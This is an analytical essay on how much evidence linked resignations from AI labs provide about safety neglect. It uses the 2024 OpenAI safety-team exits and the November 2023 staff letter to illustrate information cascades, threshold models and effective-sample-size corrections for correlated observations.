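Contagion only as strong as in the shops could not explain the 2024 safety departures at OpenAI. Ordinary turnover would account for only five or six of the roughly 14 exits. To make up the difference, each ordinary exit would have had to cause about 1.5 more, over six times the 0.23 found in the shops. Only layoffs had an effect that large there, and a layoff announcement is partly a common cause, since it makes everyone worry about their job at once.

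Colleagues' exits may affect a safety team more than a shop, however. Felps and colleagues suspected that their results were stronger at the bank because its branches were small and staff mainly saw each other. OpenAI's Superalignment team had only about 20 members and lost both of its leaders within days. But if the other 18 would normally have left at a rate of 18% a year, even Stehlík's figures in the table for the loss of a manager imply only about one extra resignation over the following six months.

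Other differences between shops and labs could make contagion stronger or weaker. Many safety researchers chose their employer partly for its stated purpose, so a respected colleague's resignation may shake their confidence more than it would shake a shop assistant's. But AI labs can offer very large sums to people thinking of leaving, and unvested shares give employees a reason to stay that is unrelated to their colleagues. Only a study of exits at the labs could show which differences matter most.

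### Ties among safety staff

The best-documented ties among people in the resignation waves are through work, such as a shared team or manager. Sutskever and Leike are the only people for whom anyone reported influence as well as a connection.

Other ties between colleagues may predate their time at a lab. AI safety is a small field, and many of its researchers entered it through effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and regards AI risk as a priority. Some trained on the same programmes, such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and some have shared houses in the San Francisco Bay Area. People with this background may have read the same arguments and formed similar expectations of a lab before working at one.

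News reports about the waves of resignations usually mention people's teams and new employers, but seldom mention who had been friends, housemates or fellow trainees. They also usually leave out when each person first thought of leaving and whom they talked to about it. These details would help to distinguish influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. For example, if Ben accepted another job before hearing about Ana's plans, Ana's exit can't have caused Ben's.

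An outsider would also need to know about the friendships of the people who stayed. If everyone in a team of 30 has ten friends on it, any two people have about a one-in-three chance of being friends. Two people who leave will therefore often be friends, even if neither their friendship nor whatever made them friends affected their decisions. Their friendship is a reason to suspect a link only if pairs of leavers are friends more often than chance would predict.

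### Influence and shared outlook weaken evidence differently

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that Ana and Ben each have a 30% chance of leaving a negligent lab and a 10% chance of leaving a careful one. If they decide separately, each exit has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the two together raise the probability that the lab is negligent from 20% to 69%.

If Ana's exit raises Ben's chance of leaving by 20 percentage points at either kind of lab, her exit still has a ratio of 3, but his has a ratio of only 50/30, or about 1.7. The two exits together have a ratio of 5, which raises the probability of neglect to 56%. A stronger influence would bring the ratio for Ben's exit closer to 1.

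Influence has the opposite effect if Ben stays. His decision is then slightly better evidence that the lab is careful, because he had an extra reason to go. With the influence, he would have a 50% chance of staying at a negligent lab and a 70% chance at a careful one, a ratio of about 0.71. Without it, the chances would be 70% and 90%, a ratio of about 0.78.

A shared outlook can weaken the evidence from both exits. Suppose Ana and Ben don't influence each other, but there is an even chance that both believe nobody should be building more powerful AI. If they do, each has a 50% chance of leaving, whether or not the lab neglects safety. If they don't, the original 30% and 10% chances apply.

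Ana's chance of leaving is then 40% at a negligent lab and 30% at a careful one, a ratio of 1.33. The chance that both leave is 17% at a negligent lab (0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.3²) and 13% at a careful one (0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.1²), a ratio of 1.31. The probability of neglect is about 25% both after Ana's exit alone and after both exits, because Ben's exit also makes it more likely that the two friends object to building powerful AI, which would explain both exits at a careful lab.

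How much independent evidence friends' resignations provide depends on what the friends have in common. Two researchers might learn from the same mentor how to recognise careless safety testing, then each find serious problems on separate projects and resign. Because they judge the lab in the same way, a flaw in what the mentor taught could mislead them both. But if the method is sound, they have still made two separate observations of the lab.

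Comparing the leavers with people who resemble them can help to separate influence from a shared outlook. Shalizi and Thomas describe a version in which researchers find a third person who is similar to the first two but could not have influenced the one they are studying. For Ben, this might be someone at the same lab who attended the same training programme as Ana but whom Ben has never met. If exits by such people predict Ben's exit as well as Ana's does, influence is probably not the reason. If Ana's exit predicts it much better, the difference may be due to influence or to something that happened only on their team.

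## Can people leave mainly because others have left?

A colleague's exit can change someone's mind even without friendship, recruitment or loss of teamwork. Suppose two respected researchers resign from a lab. A third, who has seen nothing alarming, may reasonably think the two know something, and leave as well. A fourth then sees three exits. If everyone reasons like this, dozens of people could leave because of what two of them knew. This would be an information cascade, which can happen even when everyone is acting rationally.

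### The cascade model, one person at a time

The standard model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), in which people decide in turn whether to adopt some behaviour. Suppose the behaviour is leaving a lab, which is the right choice if the lab neglects safety and the wrong one if it doesn't. Staff initially think the two kinds of lab equally likely. Each person sees what everyone before them did and has a private signal, something worrying or reassuring that only they have seen. The signal is right 70% of the time, so 70% of people at a negligent lab get a worrying one, compared with 30% at a careful lab. The signals are independent of one another, given whether the lab is negligent. Anyone who finds leaving and staying equally attractive tosses a coin.

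Ana decides first. She has only her own signal to go on, so she leaves if it is worrying and stays if it is reassuring. Everyone else can work out her signal from what she does.

Ben decides next. If his signal is worrying, he has two worrying signals, counting Ana's, and he leaves. If it is reassuring, it exactly cancels Ana's, so he tosses a coin. His chance of leaving is therefore 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 at a negligent lab and 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 at a careful one. Suppose he leaves too.

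Carla has seen two exits. Even if her own signal is reassuring, the probability that the lab neglects safety is 57%, so she leaves. She would also have left with a worrying signal, so nobody can tell from her exit which signal she had. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as Carla and leaves for the same reason, as does everyone after that.

If Ben had stayed after Ana left, the others would have known that his signal was reassuring. The two signals would have cancelled, and Carla would have had only her own signal to go on, as Ana did. Two stays at the start would have set off a cascade of staying. The chance that no cascade of either kind has begun is 21% after two decisions and less than 1% after six.

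An outsider who sees Ana and Ben leave can calculate the likelihood ratio from the probability of two exits at each kind of lab:

P(two exits | negligent lab) = 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595

P(two exits | careful lab) = 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195

The ratio is about 3.05. Ana's exit contributes 2.33 of this and Ben's multiplies it by 1.31. From Carla on, every exit has a ratio of 1. The table compares this with the result of counting each exit in full, for an outsider who starts at 20%. (The outsider's prior can differ from the staff's, because the ratio depends only on how the staff choose.)

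| Exits in a row | Ratio in a cascade | Probability of neglect | Ratio if every exit counts in full | Probability of neglect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.33 | 37% | 2.33 | 37% |
| 2 | 3.05 | 43% | 5.4 | 58% |
| 3 | 3.05 | 43% | 12.7 | 76% |
| 5 | 3.05 | 43% | 69 | 95% |
| 10 | 3.05 | 43% | about 4,800 | 99.9% |

Cascades are wrong 25% of the time, whether people are leaving a careful lab or staying at a negligent one. Someone who ignored their colleagues would be wrong 30% of the time, so watching them barely helps. If ten people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong only 10% of the time. The outcome also depends heavily on the order of the signals. If two worrying signals come before two reassuring ones, all four people leave, but if the order is reversed, all four stay.

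### Do people really ignore what they know?

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. Subjects each saw a private draw from one of the urns, then took turns announcing which urn they thought it came from, and earned money if they were right. When the early guesses made it rational to follow the crowd, cascades formed in most cases.

However, following the crowd doesn't prove that people are using Bayesian updating. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) tested whether they do and found little support for it. The rule "follow your own signal" explained the subjects' choices much better.

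The larger reviews also found that people rely too much on their own signals. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments and found that the average subject went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, whereas a rational subject would do so once the odds passed 1 to 1. When following others was the better choice, subjects did so only 44% of the time.

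Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (2012) argued that this overstated the mistake. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told subjects the true figure. Using the true figures and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions, they found that people followed others 60% of the time when they should, and followed their own signal 92% of the time when they should. Subjects typically switched to the crowd when the chance that their own signal was wrong reached 61% (odds of about 1.6 to 1). Someone in Carla's position, with a reassuring signal and a 57% chance that it is wrong, would therefore stay more often than leave.

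This stubbornness helps an outsider, because later exits still reflect some private information. As a rough illustration, suppose that from the third decision on, 92% of people with a worrying signal and 60% of those with a reassuring one leave. The chance of another exit is then 82% at a negligent lab and 70% at a careful one, a ratio of 1.18. Eight such exits after the first two would bring the total ratio for ten to about 12, and the probability of neglect to 75%. That ratio is well above 3.05 but far below 4,800. The 60% is an average over many situations, and people are probably more willing to follow a long run of exits than a short one.

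### How an AI lab differs from the model

Researchers on a safety team talk to each other every day, but the people in the model can't. If everyone could see everyone else's signals, a large group would almost certainly reach the right answer, but the outsider would still see only the result. Suppose ten researchers share everything they know and all leave if most of their signals are worrying, tossing one coin to decide if there is a tie. The ratio for their ten exits is about 9. This is higher than in a silent cascade because the decision used more information, but the outsider learns only that at least half of the signals were worrying, not that all ten were.

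People usually share much less than this in conversation. In their later review, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that people often pass on one or two reasons rather than everything they have heard. They also analyze a version of the model in which each person learns the previous person's private signal as well as their choice. Wrong cascades still form in that version and can last forever.

Differences in how much people know can make a wave either less or more informative. If Ana's signal is right 75% of the time and everyone else's 70%, Ben follows her whatever he has seen, and so does everyone after him. The whole wave then has a ratio of 3, all from Ana's exit. But if Ana's and Ben's signals are both right 70% of the time, someone whose signal is right 80% of the time would ignore their exits and follow their own signal, so that person's exit would have a ratio of 4 even in the middle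 of a wave. An outsider therefore learns more if the best-informed people leave last. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

At OpenAI in 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo left before Sutskever and Leike, who ran the Superalignment team and probably knew more about its standing in the company. That order is more informative than the reverse would have been. The eight people whose exits Goldman reported that August left after both leaders, so there is more reason to suspect that some of them left because others had.

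A little new public information can also end a cascade and make exits informative again. Suppose that after Ana and Ben leave, an outside auditor publishes a reassuring report that is as reliable as one employee's signal. Carla now stays if her own signal is reassuring and leaves if it is worrying, so her exit has a ratio of 2.33, as Ana's did. Exits that continue after credible good news about a lab are therefore much better evidence than exits that continue without such news.

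### What a high price does to the evidence

Leaving a frontier lab can mean giving up a lot of pay and unvested shares, so staff should need more than a slight suspicion to resign. Suppose they leave only if they are at least two-thirds sure that the lab neglects safety, and that, like the outsider, they start out 20% sure. Suppose also that at a negligent lab, 20% of staff have strong evidence of neglect, 40% have a mild worry and 40% have seen nothing wrong. At a careful lab, the figures are 2%, 28% and 70%.

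The first person to decide leaves only with strong evidence, so that exit has a ratio of 10 and raises the probability of neglect to 71%. A mild worry is then enough for the second person, who has a 60% chance of leaving a negligent lab and a 30% chance of leaving a careful one. That exit has a ratio of 2 and raises the probability to 83%. Even someone who has seen nothing wrong is then 74% sure of neglect, so the third person and everyone after them leave whatever they have seen.

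When leaving requires a large sacrifice, the first exits are therefore more informative, but a cascade can still happen. A decision to stay is also less informative. If the first person stays, the ratio is about 0.8, because most people at a negligent lab would have stayed too.

If checking how the lab treats safety takes any effort, Ben has no reason to do it once Ana has left. At most, his own signal would cancel hers, and he would then do just as well by copying her. Everyone after him reasons the same way, so the whole wave depends on Ana's signal. This applies less to safety researchers, who see how the lab treats safety in their ordinary work, than to an engineer elsewhere in the company who hears that the researchers are leaving.

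Milder forms of protest don't always help, even though they give people a way to show how worried they are. Suppose that leaving for no good reason is as bad as staying at a negligent lab, and that complaining internally is a quarter as bad as either mistake, whether or not the lab is negligent. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, someone who follows a signal that is right 70% of the time has an expected loss of 0.3, while someone who complains has a loss of 0.25. Ana therefore complains whether her signal is worrying or reassuring, so nobody learns anything from her choice, and everyone after her complains too. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' version of this problem, though, people end up much closer to the right choice when they have five evenly spaced options.

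### When people can choose their moment

People at a lab who have doubts can wait to see what others do before deciding whether to leave, and those who know least gain the most from waiting. In a 1997 model by Zhang, described by Bikhchandani and colleagues, everyone waits until the person with the most accurate information acts, and then all the others immediately follow. If resignations worked this way, outsiders would see a long period with no departures and then many at once, but all of those departures together would reflect only the first person's information.

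In Caplin and Leahy's model, a long calm also ends in a sudden wave, but its early leavers act on months of separate observations. So the suddenness of a wave doesn't show how informative it is. The number of people who decided to leave before learning of anyone else's decision is a better guide.

Waiting can also prevent a wave that should have happened. In Chamley and Gale's 1994 model, only some people get the chance to invest, and more people get it when conditions are good. Having the chance is therefore an encouraging sign, but each person would like to see how many others invest first. If everyone waited, nobody would learn anything, so each person invests immediately with some probability and otherwise waits. If few people invest at first, the rest become pessimistic and investment can stop altogether.

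Something similar could happen to researchers who have each found a safety failure at a lab. Each waits to see whether anyone resigns, and when nobody does, each takes that as a sign that nobody else has found a problem. The lack of a wave of resignations is then weaker evidence that the lab is careful than it appears. But those who leave in the first round decide without seeing each other's choices, so their number is informative.

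Gul and Lundholm showed in 1995 that people can learn from one another and end up making similar choices without a cascade. In their model, people decide when to act and choose from a continuous range of actions, so each choice shows exactly what the person believes. Only the last two people to act do so close together in time, so Bikhchandani and colleagues consider cascades a clearer explanation for a cluster in time. Resignation is a choice between two options, so it doesn't show how sure the person was. What someone is willing to give up can show more. The shares that Kokotajlo risked suggest a strong belief, whereas leaving the day after a bonus does not.

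### The people who stay

The public hears about exits but not about decisions to stay. If employees also saw only exits, and had no idea how many colleagues had already decided to stay, a cascade could only run towards leaving. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe such a model, by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck, in which a large population is certain to cascade towards the visible choice, whether or not it is right. Under those conditions, even a careful lab would eventually have a wave of exits. But if people have some idea of how many others have already decided, they can learn from a low number of exits, and cascades can go either way. Members of a 30-person team do have some idea, because they know who is still there.

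Outsiders are more likely to be misled. Suppose two people leave a team of 30. In the simple model, if the first two people to decide had left, all 30 would have gone. Since 28 stayed, a decision to stay must have cancelled each exit, and a cascade of staying must have followed. The likelihood ratio is 0.195/0.595, or 0.33, which lowers the probability of neglect from 20% to 8%. An outsider who hears only about the two exits would raise it from 20% to 43%.

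This also shows that the simple model can't fully explain OpenAI's losses in 2024. In that model, a cascade of leaving never stops by itself, but by Kokotajlo's estimate about half of the AGI safety staff were still there in August, so the staff were not all simply doing what the people before them had done. Those who stayed may have trusted their own signals, as laboratory subjects tend to, or they may have had more to lose by leaving.

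Callander and Hörner showed that a person who goes against the crowd may know more than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate this with tourists and locals choosing a restaurant. Tourists copy whomever they see, so a diner who walks away from the popular choice is probably a local. Coxon left Anthropic when nobody else is known to have done so, so copying is an unlikely explanation. However, Coxon had worked there for only four months and complained mainly about a race between companies, which outsiders could already see. A person may also go against the crowd because they have unusual values.

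### Waiting for someone else to go first

Some people already believe their lab is negligent but stay because they are afraid to be the first to leave. They may fear for their reputation, or doubt that anyone would take a lone critic seriously. A colleague's exit makes leaving safer for them without giving them any new information about the lab.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person will riot alone, another needs to see one rioter, a third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts rioting, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If we replace the person who needs one rioter with someone who needs two, only the first person riots, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

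From the late 1980s the economist Timur Kuran developed a related account of why people hide their political opinions, a behavior he called preference falsification. A government can seem secure while most citizens want it gone, because each sees only the others' pretended support. When a few people protest openly, protesting becomes a little safer for the next few, and the government can fall within weeks.

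Suppose ten researchers at a lab have the same private signals as before, right 70% of the time, but differ in courage. One is willing to leave alone, one needs a single earlier exit, one needs two, and so on up to nine. None leaves without a worrying signal, so all ten leave only if all ten signals are worrying, and the ratio is 0.7^10 / 0.3^10, or about 4,800. The exits look the same as in the cascade, and each later one still depends on those before it, but here every exit should be counted in full.

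If instead the researcher who needs one earlier exit has a reassuring signal, the wave stops after one exit, and the remaining eight stay whatever they have seen. The bravest person's worrying signal and the next person's reassuring one cancel, so the overall ratio is 1. An outsider who counted everyone who stayed as evidence of a careful lab would be badly wrong, because most of them would have stayed even with a worrying signal. If the wave stops after three exits, the ratio is 5.4.

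The later exits are good evidence only if the hidden belief concerns safety, rather than pay or a difficult manager. One exit can also embolden some colleagues and persuade others. To tell these effects apart, an outsider needs to know what the later leavers thought before anyone left. A memo, a formal complaint or a job application from months earlier suggests a person was waiting for the right moment. Someone who had praised the lab's safety work until the first resignation was more likely following others. Good news about the lab is another test, because it can end a cascade but would do little to stop people who have strong evidence of their own.

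### The letter of November 2023

The largest threatened wave at any AI lab lasted only a few days. When OpenAI's board fired Altman for a lack of candour on Friday 17 November 2023, the news surprised employees, according to the NPR report carried by Connecticut Public (2023). On Monday an open letter began to circulate among staff, who threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

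Fortune (2023) reported that day that more than 500 people had signed the letter, and Connecticut Public later put the number at around 700. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press had a copy of the letter but could not confirm that all the signatures came from employees (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The mass departure never happened, because Altman returned.

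The 97% of staff who signed may not have each judged independently that the board was wrong, because conditions were close to ideal for a cascade. Most employees had little private information about how candid Altman had been with the board, and they could follow the growing number of signatures. They could also see that Sutskever, who was much better informed, had signed. He had helped to remove Altman, but on Monday morning he said that he deeply regretted it and joined the threat to quit (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). An employee who learned that a board member had changed sides had good reason to give that more weight than any doubts of their own. Yet The Irish Times reported that staff had been putting Sutskever under growing pressure to switch, so the revolt may have influenced his decision to sign.

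The staff also shared a financial motive. OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and Fortune considered the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. Fortune's writer also understood that an investor had helped draft the petition. The financial motive would have produced a great many signatures whether or not the board's complaint was justified.

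Finally, some people may have signed because they were afraid not to. Once 747 people had signed, only 23 had not, and those 23 might have had to explain themselves if Altman returned. Aschenbrenner, one of the few known to have refused, reported pressure to sign, according to thezvi. The blogger suggested that if a large share of the people who refuse to sign such a letter are gone six months later, they may have felt unwelcome or disagreed with the company's direction. Each new signature made the remaining holdouts more conspicuous, so the later signatures are probably the weakest evidence of what people believed. This is Granovetter's process again, but with fear pushing people to join the majority rather than to hide their dissent.

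Even refusals to sign the letter are easy to misread as support for the old board. Aschenbrenner refused to sign, but he agreed that the board should resign. He objected that the letter did not ask for the new board to be independent.

The best evidence that signing didn't always mean approval of Altman is the earlier conduct of two signatories, Murati and Sutskever. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of later reporting, Murati had expressed doubts about Altman's leadership to board members, and she and Sutskever had begun to document his actions. Both then signed the letter calling for his return. Their signatures don't show whether they were hiding their views or sincerely preferred his return to the collapse of the company.

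Both had left OpenAI by the following autumn. Fortune (2024) reported that Murati had shared the staff's slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", during the crisis, and that only three of the company's 11 founders remained, one of them on sabbatical. On Kuran's account, some people who had signed under pressure would leave later, when they could do so without defying everyone around them. But people also change their minds in ten months, and no one has published a comparison of how fast signatories and non-signatories left.

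The resignations of safety staff in 2024 are better evidence of what those staff believed than the signatures are of what the signers believed. The staff actually gave up their jobs, and most of their colleagues stayed, so there was much less pressure to join them. At least two of them, Kokotajlo and Leike, also had doubts before the wave began. If Sutskever's exit finally prompted Leike to leave, it probably affected when he left more than what he believed. Leike's exit should then count for nearly as much as if he had gone first. For most of the others who left that summer, there is no public record of what they thought before their colleagues began to leave.

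## How many independent observations are linked exits worth?

An exit that depended on earlier ones can count for nearly as much as an independent exit, as Leike's probably should, or for nothing, like the later exits in a cascade. An outsider can summarize a whole wave by estimating its effective number, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the linked ones. Five linked exits with an effective number of two provide as much evidence as two independent exits.

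### Where the formula comes from

Suppose n researchers each rate how badly their lab neglects safety. The ratings are right on average, but each contains an error with variance σ² (the average squared error). The errors of any two researchers have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are the same.

The variance of the total is the sum of the n individual variances, plus ρσ² for each researcher paired with each of the others:

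variance of the total = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

The average is the total divided by n, so its variance is smaller by a factor of n²:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent ratings, the variance of the average would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and this m is the effective number.

The denominator comes from survey sampling. To save on travel, interviewers often question several people in the same village, but neighbours tend to give similar answers. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish defined the "design effect" as the variance of an estimate from the actual sample divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For equal clusters of n people, it is 1 + (n − 1)ρ. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975) gives an example with 50 people in each cluster and a ρ of 0.1, which makes the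 design effect 5.9. Fifty interviews in one village are worth about eight and a half with people chosen at random.

Kish and colleagues advised statisticians to carry ρ, rather than the design effect, from one survey to another, because the design effect depends on cluster size. The discount for linked exits likewise depends on the size of the wave. If ρ is 0.3, each exit in a wave of three is worth 0.63 of an independent one, but each exit in a wave of ten is worth 0.27. A rule such as "count linked exits at half" therefore can't be right for waves of every size.

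### The ceiling

As the number of exits (n) grows, the effective number of independent observations approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between exits, but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of exits is worth at most two independent observations.

| Exits | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
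| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

The number of independent observations that linked exits are worth has a ceiling because averaging removes only the errors that people don't share. Suppose half of the variance in each researcher's error comes from a rumour that everyone has heard, and half from things only that researcher has seen. Then ρ, the correlation between researchers' errors, is 0.5. As the number of researchers grows, their private errors cancel out, but the error from the rumour stays in the average.

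Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same formula in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, where they studied advice from experts. As Broomell and Budescu explain in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Clemen and Winkler calculated how many independent experts would leave someone with the same uncertainty as a given number of equally correlated experts.

The upper limits on what dependent sources can provide have been described as "remarkably low". The value of each additional source also falls quickly at modest correlations. If the correlation between sources (ρ) is 0.3, the second source adds 0.54 of an independent observation, the fifth adds 0.17 and the tenth adds 0.06.

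The ceiling also appears in real data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, Kohli treated the majority answer among 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges, and no larger panel with the same correlation could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

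### Five exits again

If n exits are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 3^n. For linked exits, the simplest correction is to replace n with the effective number of independent exits. With five exits and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective number is 5/3, or 1.67, and the combined ratio is 3^1.67, or about 6.2. Prior odds of 1 to 4 then become about 1.56 to 1, a probability of 61%.

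| Correlation | Effective number | Combined ratio | Probability of neglect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 243 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 51 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 12 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 43% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 cuts the combined ratio to about a fifth of its full value, but the probability falls only from 98% to 93%, because the evidence was so strong to begin with.

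The correction is exact in one case. Suppose each researcher's level of worry is a number that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), with an average of δ at a negligent lab and 0 at a careful one. The variance is σ² and the correlation ρ at both. If one researcher's worry is x, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

(δ/σ²) × (x − δ/2)

If n researchers all have the same level of worry x, the logarithm of their combined ratio is this quantity times the effective number. Multiplying the logarithm of a ratio by 1.67 raises the ratio to the power of 1.67. If their levels of worry differ, x is the average.

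*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI produces false positives in science, derives a version of this result for the average strength of correlated evidence. It cautions that the result fails for data that aren't normally distributed. Exits aren't normally distributed, because an outsider sees only whether each person left, not how worried they were.

### How far off is the formula for exits?

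With two exits, the correlation ρ is enough to calculate the exact answer. If each person leaves with probability p, then once one has left, the other's chance of leaving is p + ρ(1 − p). If p is the usual 30% at a negligent lab and 10% at a careful one, and ρ is 0.5 at both, the second person's chance of leaving after the first exit is 65% at the negligent lab and 55% at the careful one. The second exit therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.18, and the two exits together have a ratio of 3.5, compared with the 4.3 that the formula gives.

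With three or more exits, the number of independent observations they are worth also depends on what links them. Each lab's leaving rate in a given year may vary around the 30% or 10% average. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) applies a statistical model of this kind, the beta-binomial, to AI models' repeated answers to the same yes-or-no question. On one set of questions, ten answers from the same AI model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

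In this model, with ρ at 0.5, the chance that a fifth person leaves after four others have left is 86% at a negligent lab and 82% at a careful one. The five exits have a combined likelihood ratio of 4.3, compared with 6.2 under the formula. Reaching 6.2 in this model would take about 30 exits in a row.

Alternatively, the whole group might make one joint decision half the time and decide separately the other half. That also gives a correlation of 0.5, but the ratio for five exits is only 3.0.

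The earlier crisis model, in which nobody leaves without a crisis, is more worrying. In that model, the correlation between two researchers' decisions is 0.21 at a negligent lab and 0.35 at a careful one.

| What links the five decisions | Correlation | Ratio from the formula | Exact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each lab has its own leaving rate | 0.5 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| A joint decision half of the time | 0.5 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
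| A crisis | 0.21 and 0.35 | about 12 (for 0.3) | 3.0 |

In the crisis model, the formula makes five exits look like more than two observations, but they are worth exactly one. A fairly low correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that each exit adds evidence. An outsider who can name the event behind a wave of exits should model that event directly and use the formula only for links too vague to model.

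The formula is also harder to apply when people differ in how likely they are to leave. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), which uses it to count AI judges, points out that the formula compares the variances of averages directly only if everyone's errors have the same variance. The variance of a decision to leave or stay is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of leaving. That is 0.21 for someone with a 30% chance of leaving and 0.09 for someone with a 10% chance, so a group that includes both doesn't meet the condition.

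### The correlation has to hold the hypothesis fixed

In all these calculations, ρ is the correlation among labs of the same kind, either all negligent or all careful. Using the correlation across all labs instead would understate the value of good evidence.

Suppose half of all labs neglect safety. Each researcher has a 90% chance of leaving a negligent lab and a 10% chance of leaving a careful one, and nobody influences anyone else. Colleagues' decisions are then uncorrelated among negligent labs and among careful labs. Across all labs, however, their correlation is 0.64, because colleagues usually all leave a negligent lab and all stay at a careful one. Putting 0.64 into the formula would reduce five highly informative, independent observations to 1.4.

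For the same reason, published correlations between experts are not always suitable. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine used the same five facts to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Part of this came from relying on the same facts, but any two people who forecast well will also agree because both are close to the truth.

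Nobody appears to have measured ρ for exits from AI labs, and doing so would be hard. Kohli could calculate the correlation between errors because every question had an accepted answer, but there is no agreed record of which labs neglected safety. There are also only a handful of frontier labs. A single crisis affects everyone at a lab, so even a full list of who left and who stayed would give only one observation of that crisis's effect. A researcher cannot borrow a typical value from elsewhere either. In surveys, ρ is usually between 0 and 0.2, but Kish and colleagues found that it could differ by a factor of 100 between questions in the same survey.

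An outsider therefore has to estimate ρ by judgement. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared several ways of asking people how closely two quantities are related. Estimates varied less when people stated a correlation directly than when the researchers derived one from other answers. Averaging estimates from several methods could improve accuracy.

Instead of guessing a correlation (ρ) directly, one can estimate how much a colleague's departure would raise a researcher's own chance of leaving. If a researcher at a careful lab has a 10% chance of leaving this year, an estimate that the chance would be 19% if a colleague had left implies a ρ of 0.1. An estimate of 37% implies 0.3, and 55% implies 0.5.

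By this test, a ρ of 0.5 is a very strong link. Stehlík found that quitting risk rose 41% after a peer's resignation. Even if that increase lasted all year, it would raise a 10% chance of quitting only to about 14%, which implies a ρ of about 0.05. For Ana and Ben, the friends whose exits could have been due to influence or similarity, ρ was 0.12, which would make five exits worth 3.4 independent ones. A value of 0.5 or more makes sense for people who negotiated a move together or all lost the same fight, but is probably too high for people who only worked on the same team.

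### Unequal links

The people in a wave of resignations are rarely all linked equally. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges that checked product descriptions for online shops. Some were the same type of model with different instructions. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 if they came from the same model family and 0.34 if they didn't. The whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a judge from a new family improved it more than adding another version of a model it already had.

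It helps to count the clusters of exits first and then the members of each cluster. If two clusters are unconnected, their effective numbers of independent observations add up. Suppose five friends leave a lab and the correlation between each pair is 0.8. Their effective number is 1.19, so the last four exits together add only 0.19 to the first. If someone from an unconnected team then leaves, that exit adds 1.

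After the first exit from a circle, all further exits from it together add at most 1/ρ − 1 independent observations. When ρ is 0.5 or higher, that limit is 1 or less, so one equally informative exit from an unconnected team adds more than any number of further exits from the circle. If each exit has a likelihood ratio of 3, exits by five friends raise the probability of neglect from 20% to 48%, while exits by two unconnected people raise it to 69%.

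Using the average correlation for everyone would hide this. The five friends and the one outsider form ten pairs with a correlation of 0.8 and five with a correlation of 0, for an average of 0.53. With that average, the formula gives an effective number of 1.6 for the six exits. Counting by cluster gives 2.2, because the five friends together no longer get five times the outsider's weight.

Clusters within one lab usually have some connection, such as the same chief executive. Suppose six people leave, with a correlation of 0.8 within a team and 0.2 between teams. Six people from one team are worth 1.2 independent observations, three from each of two teams are worth 1.9, and one from each of six teams are worth 3.

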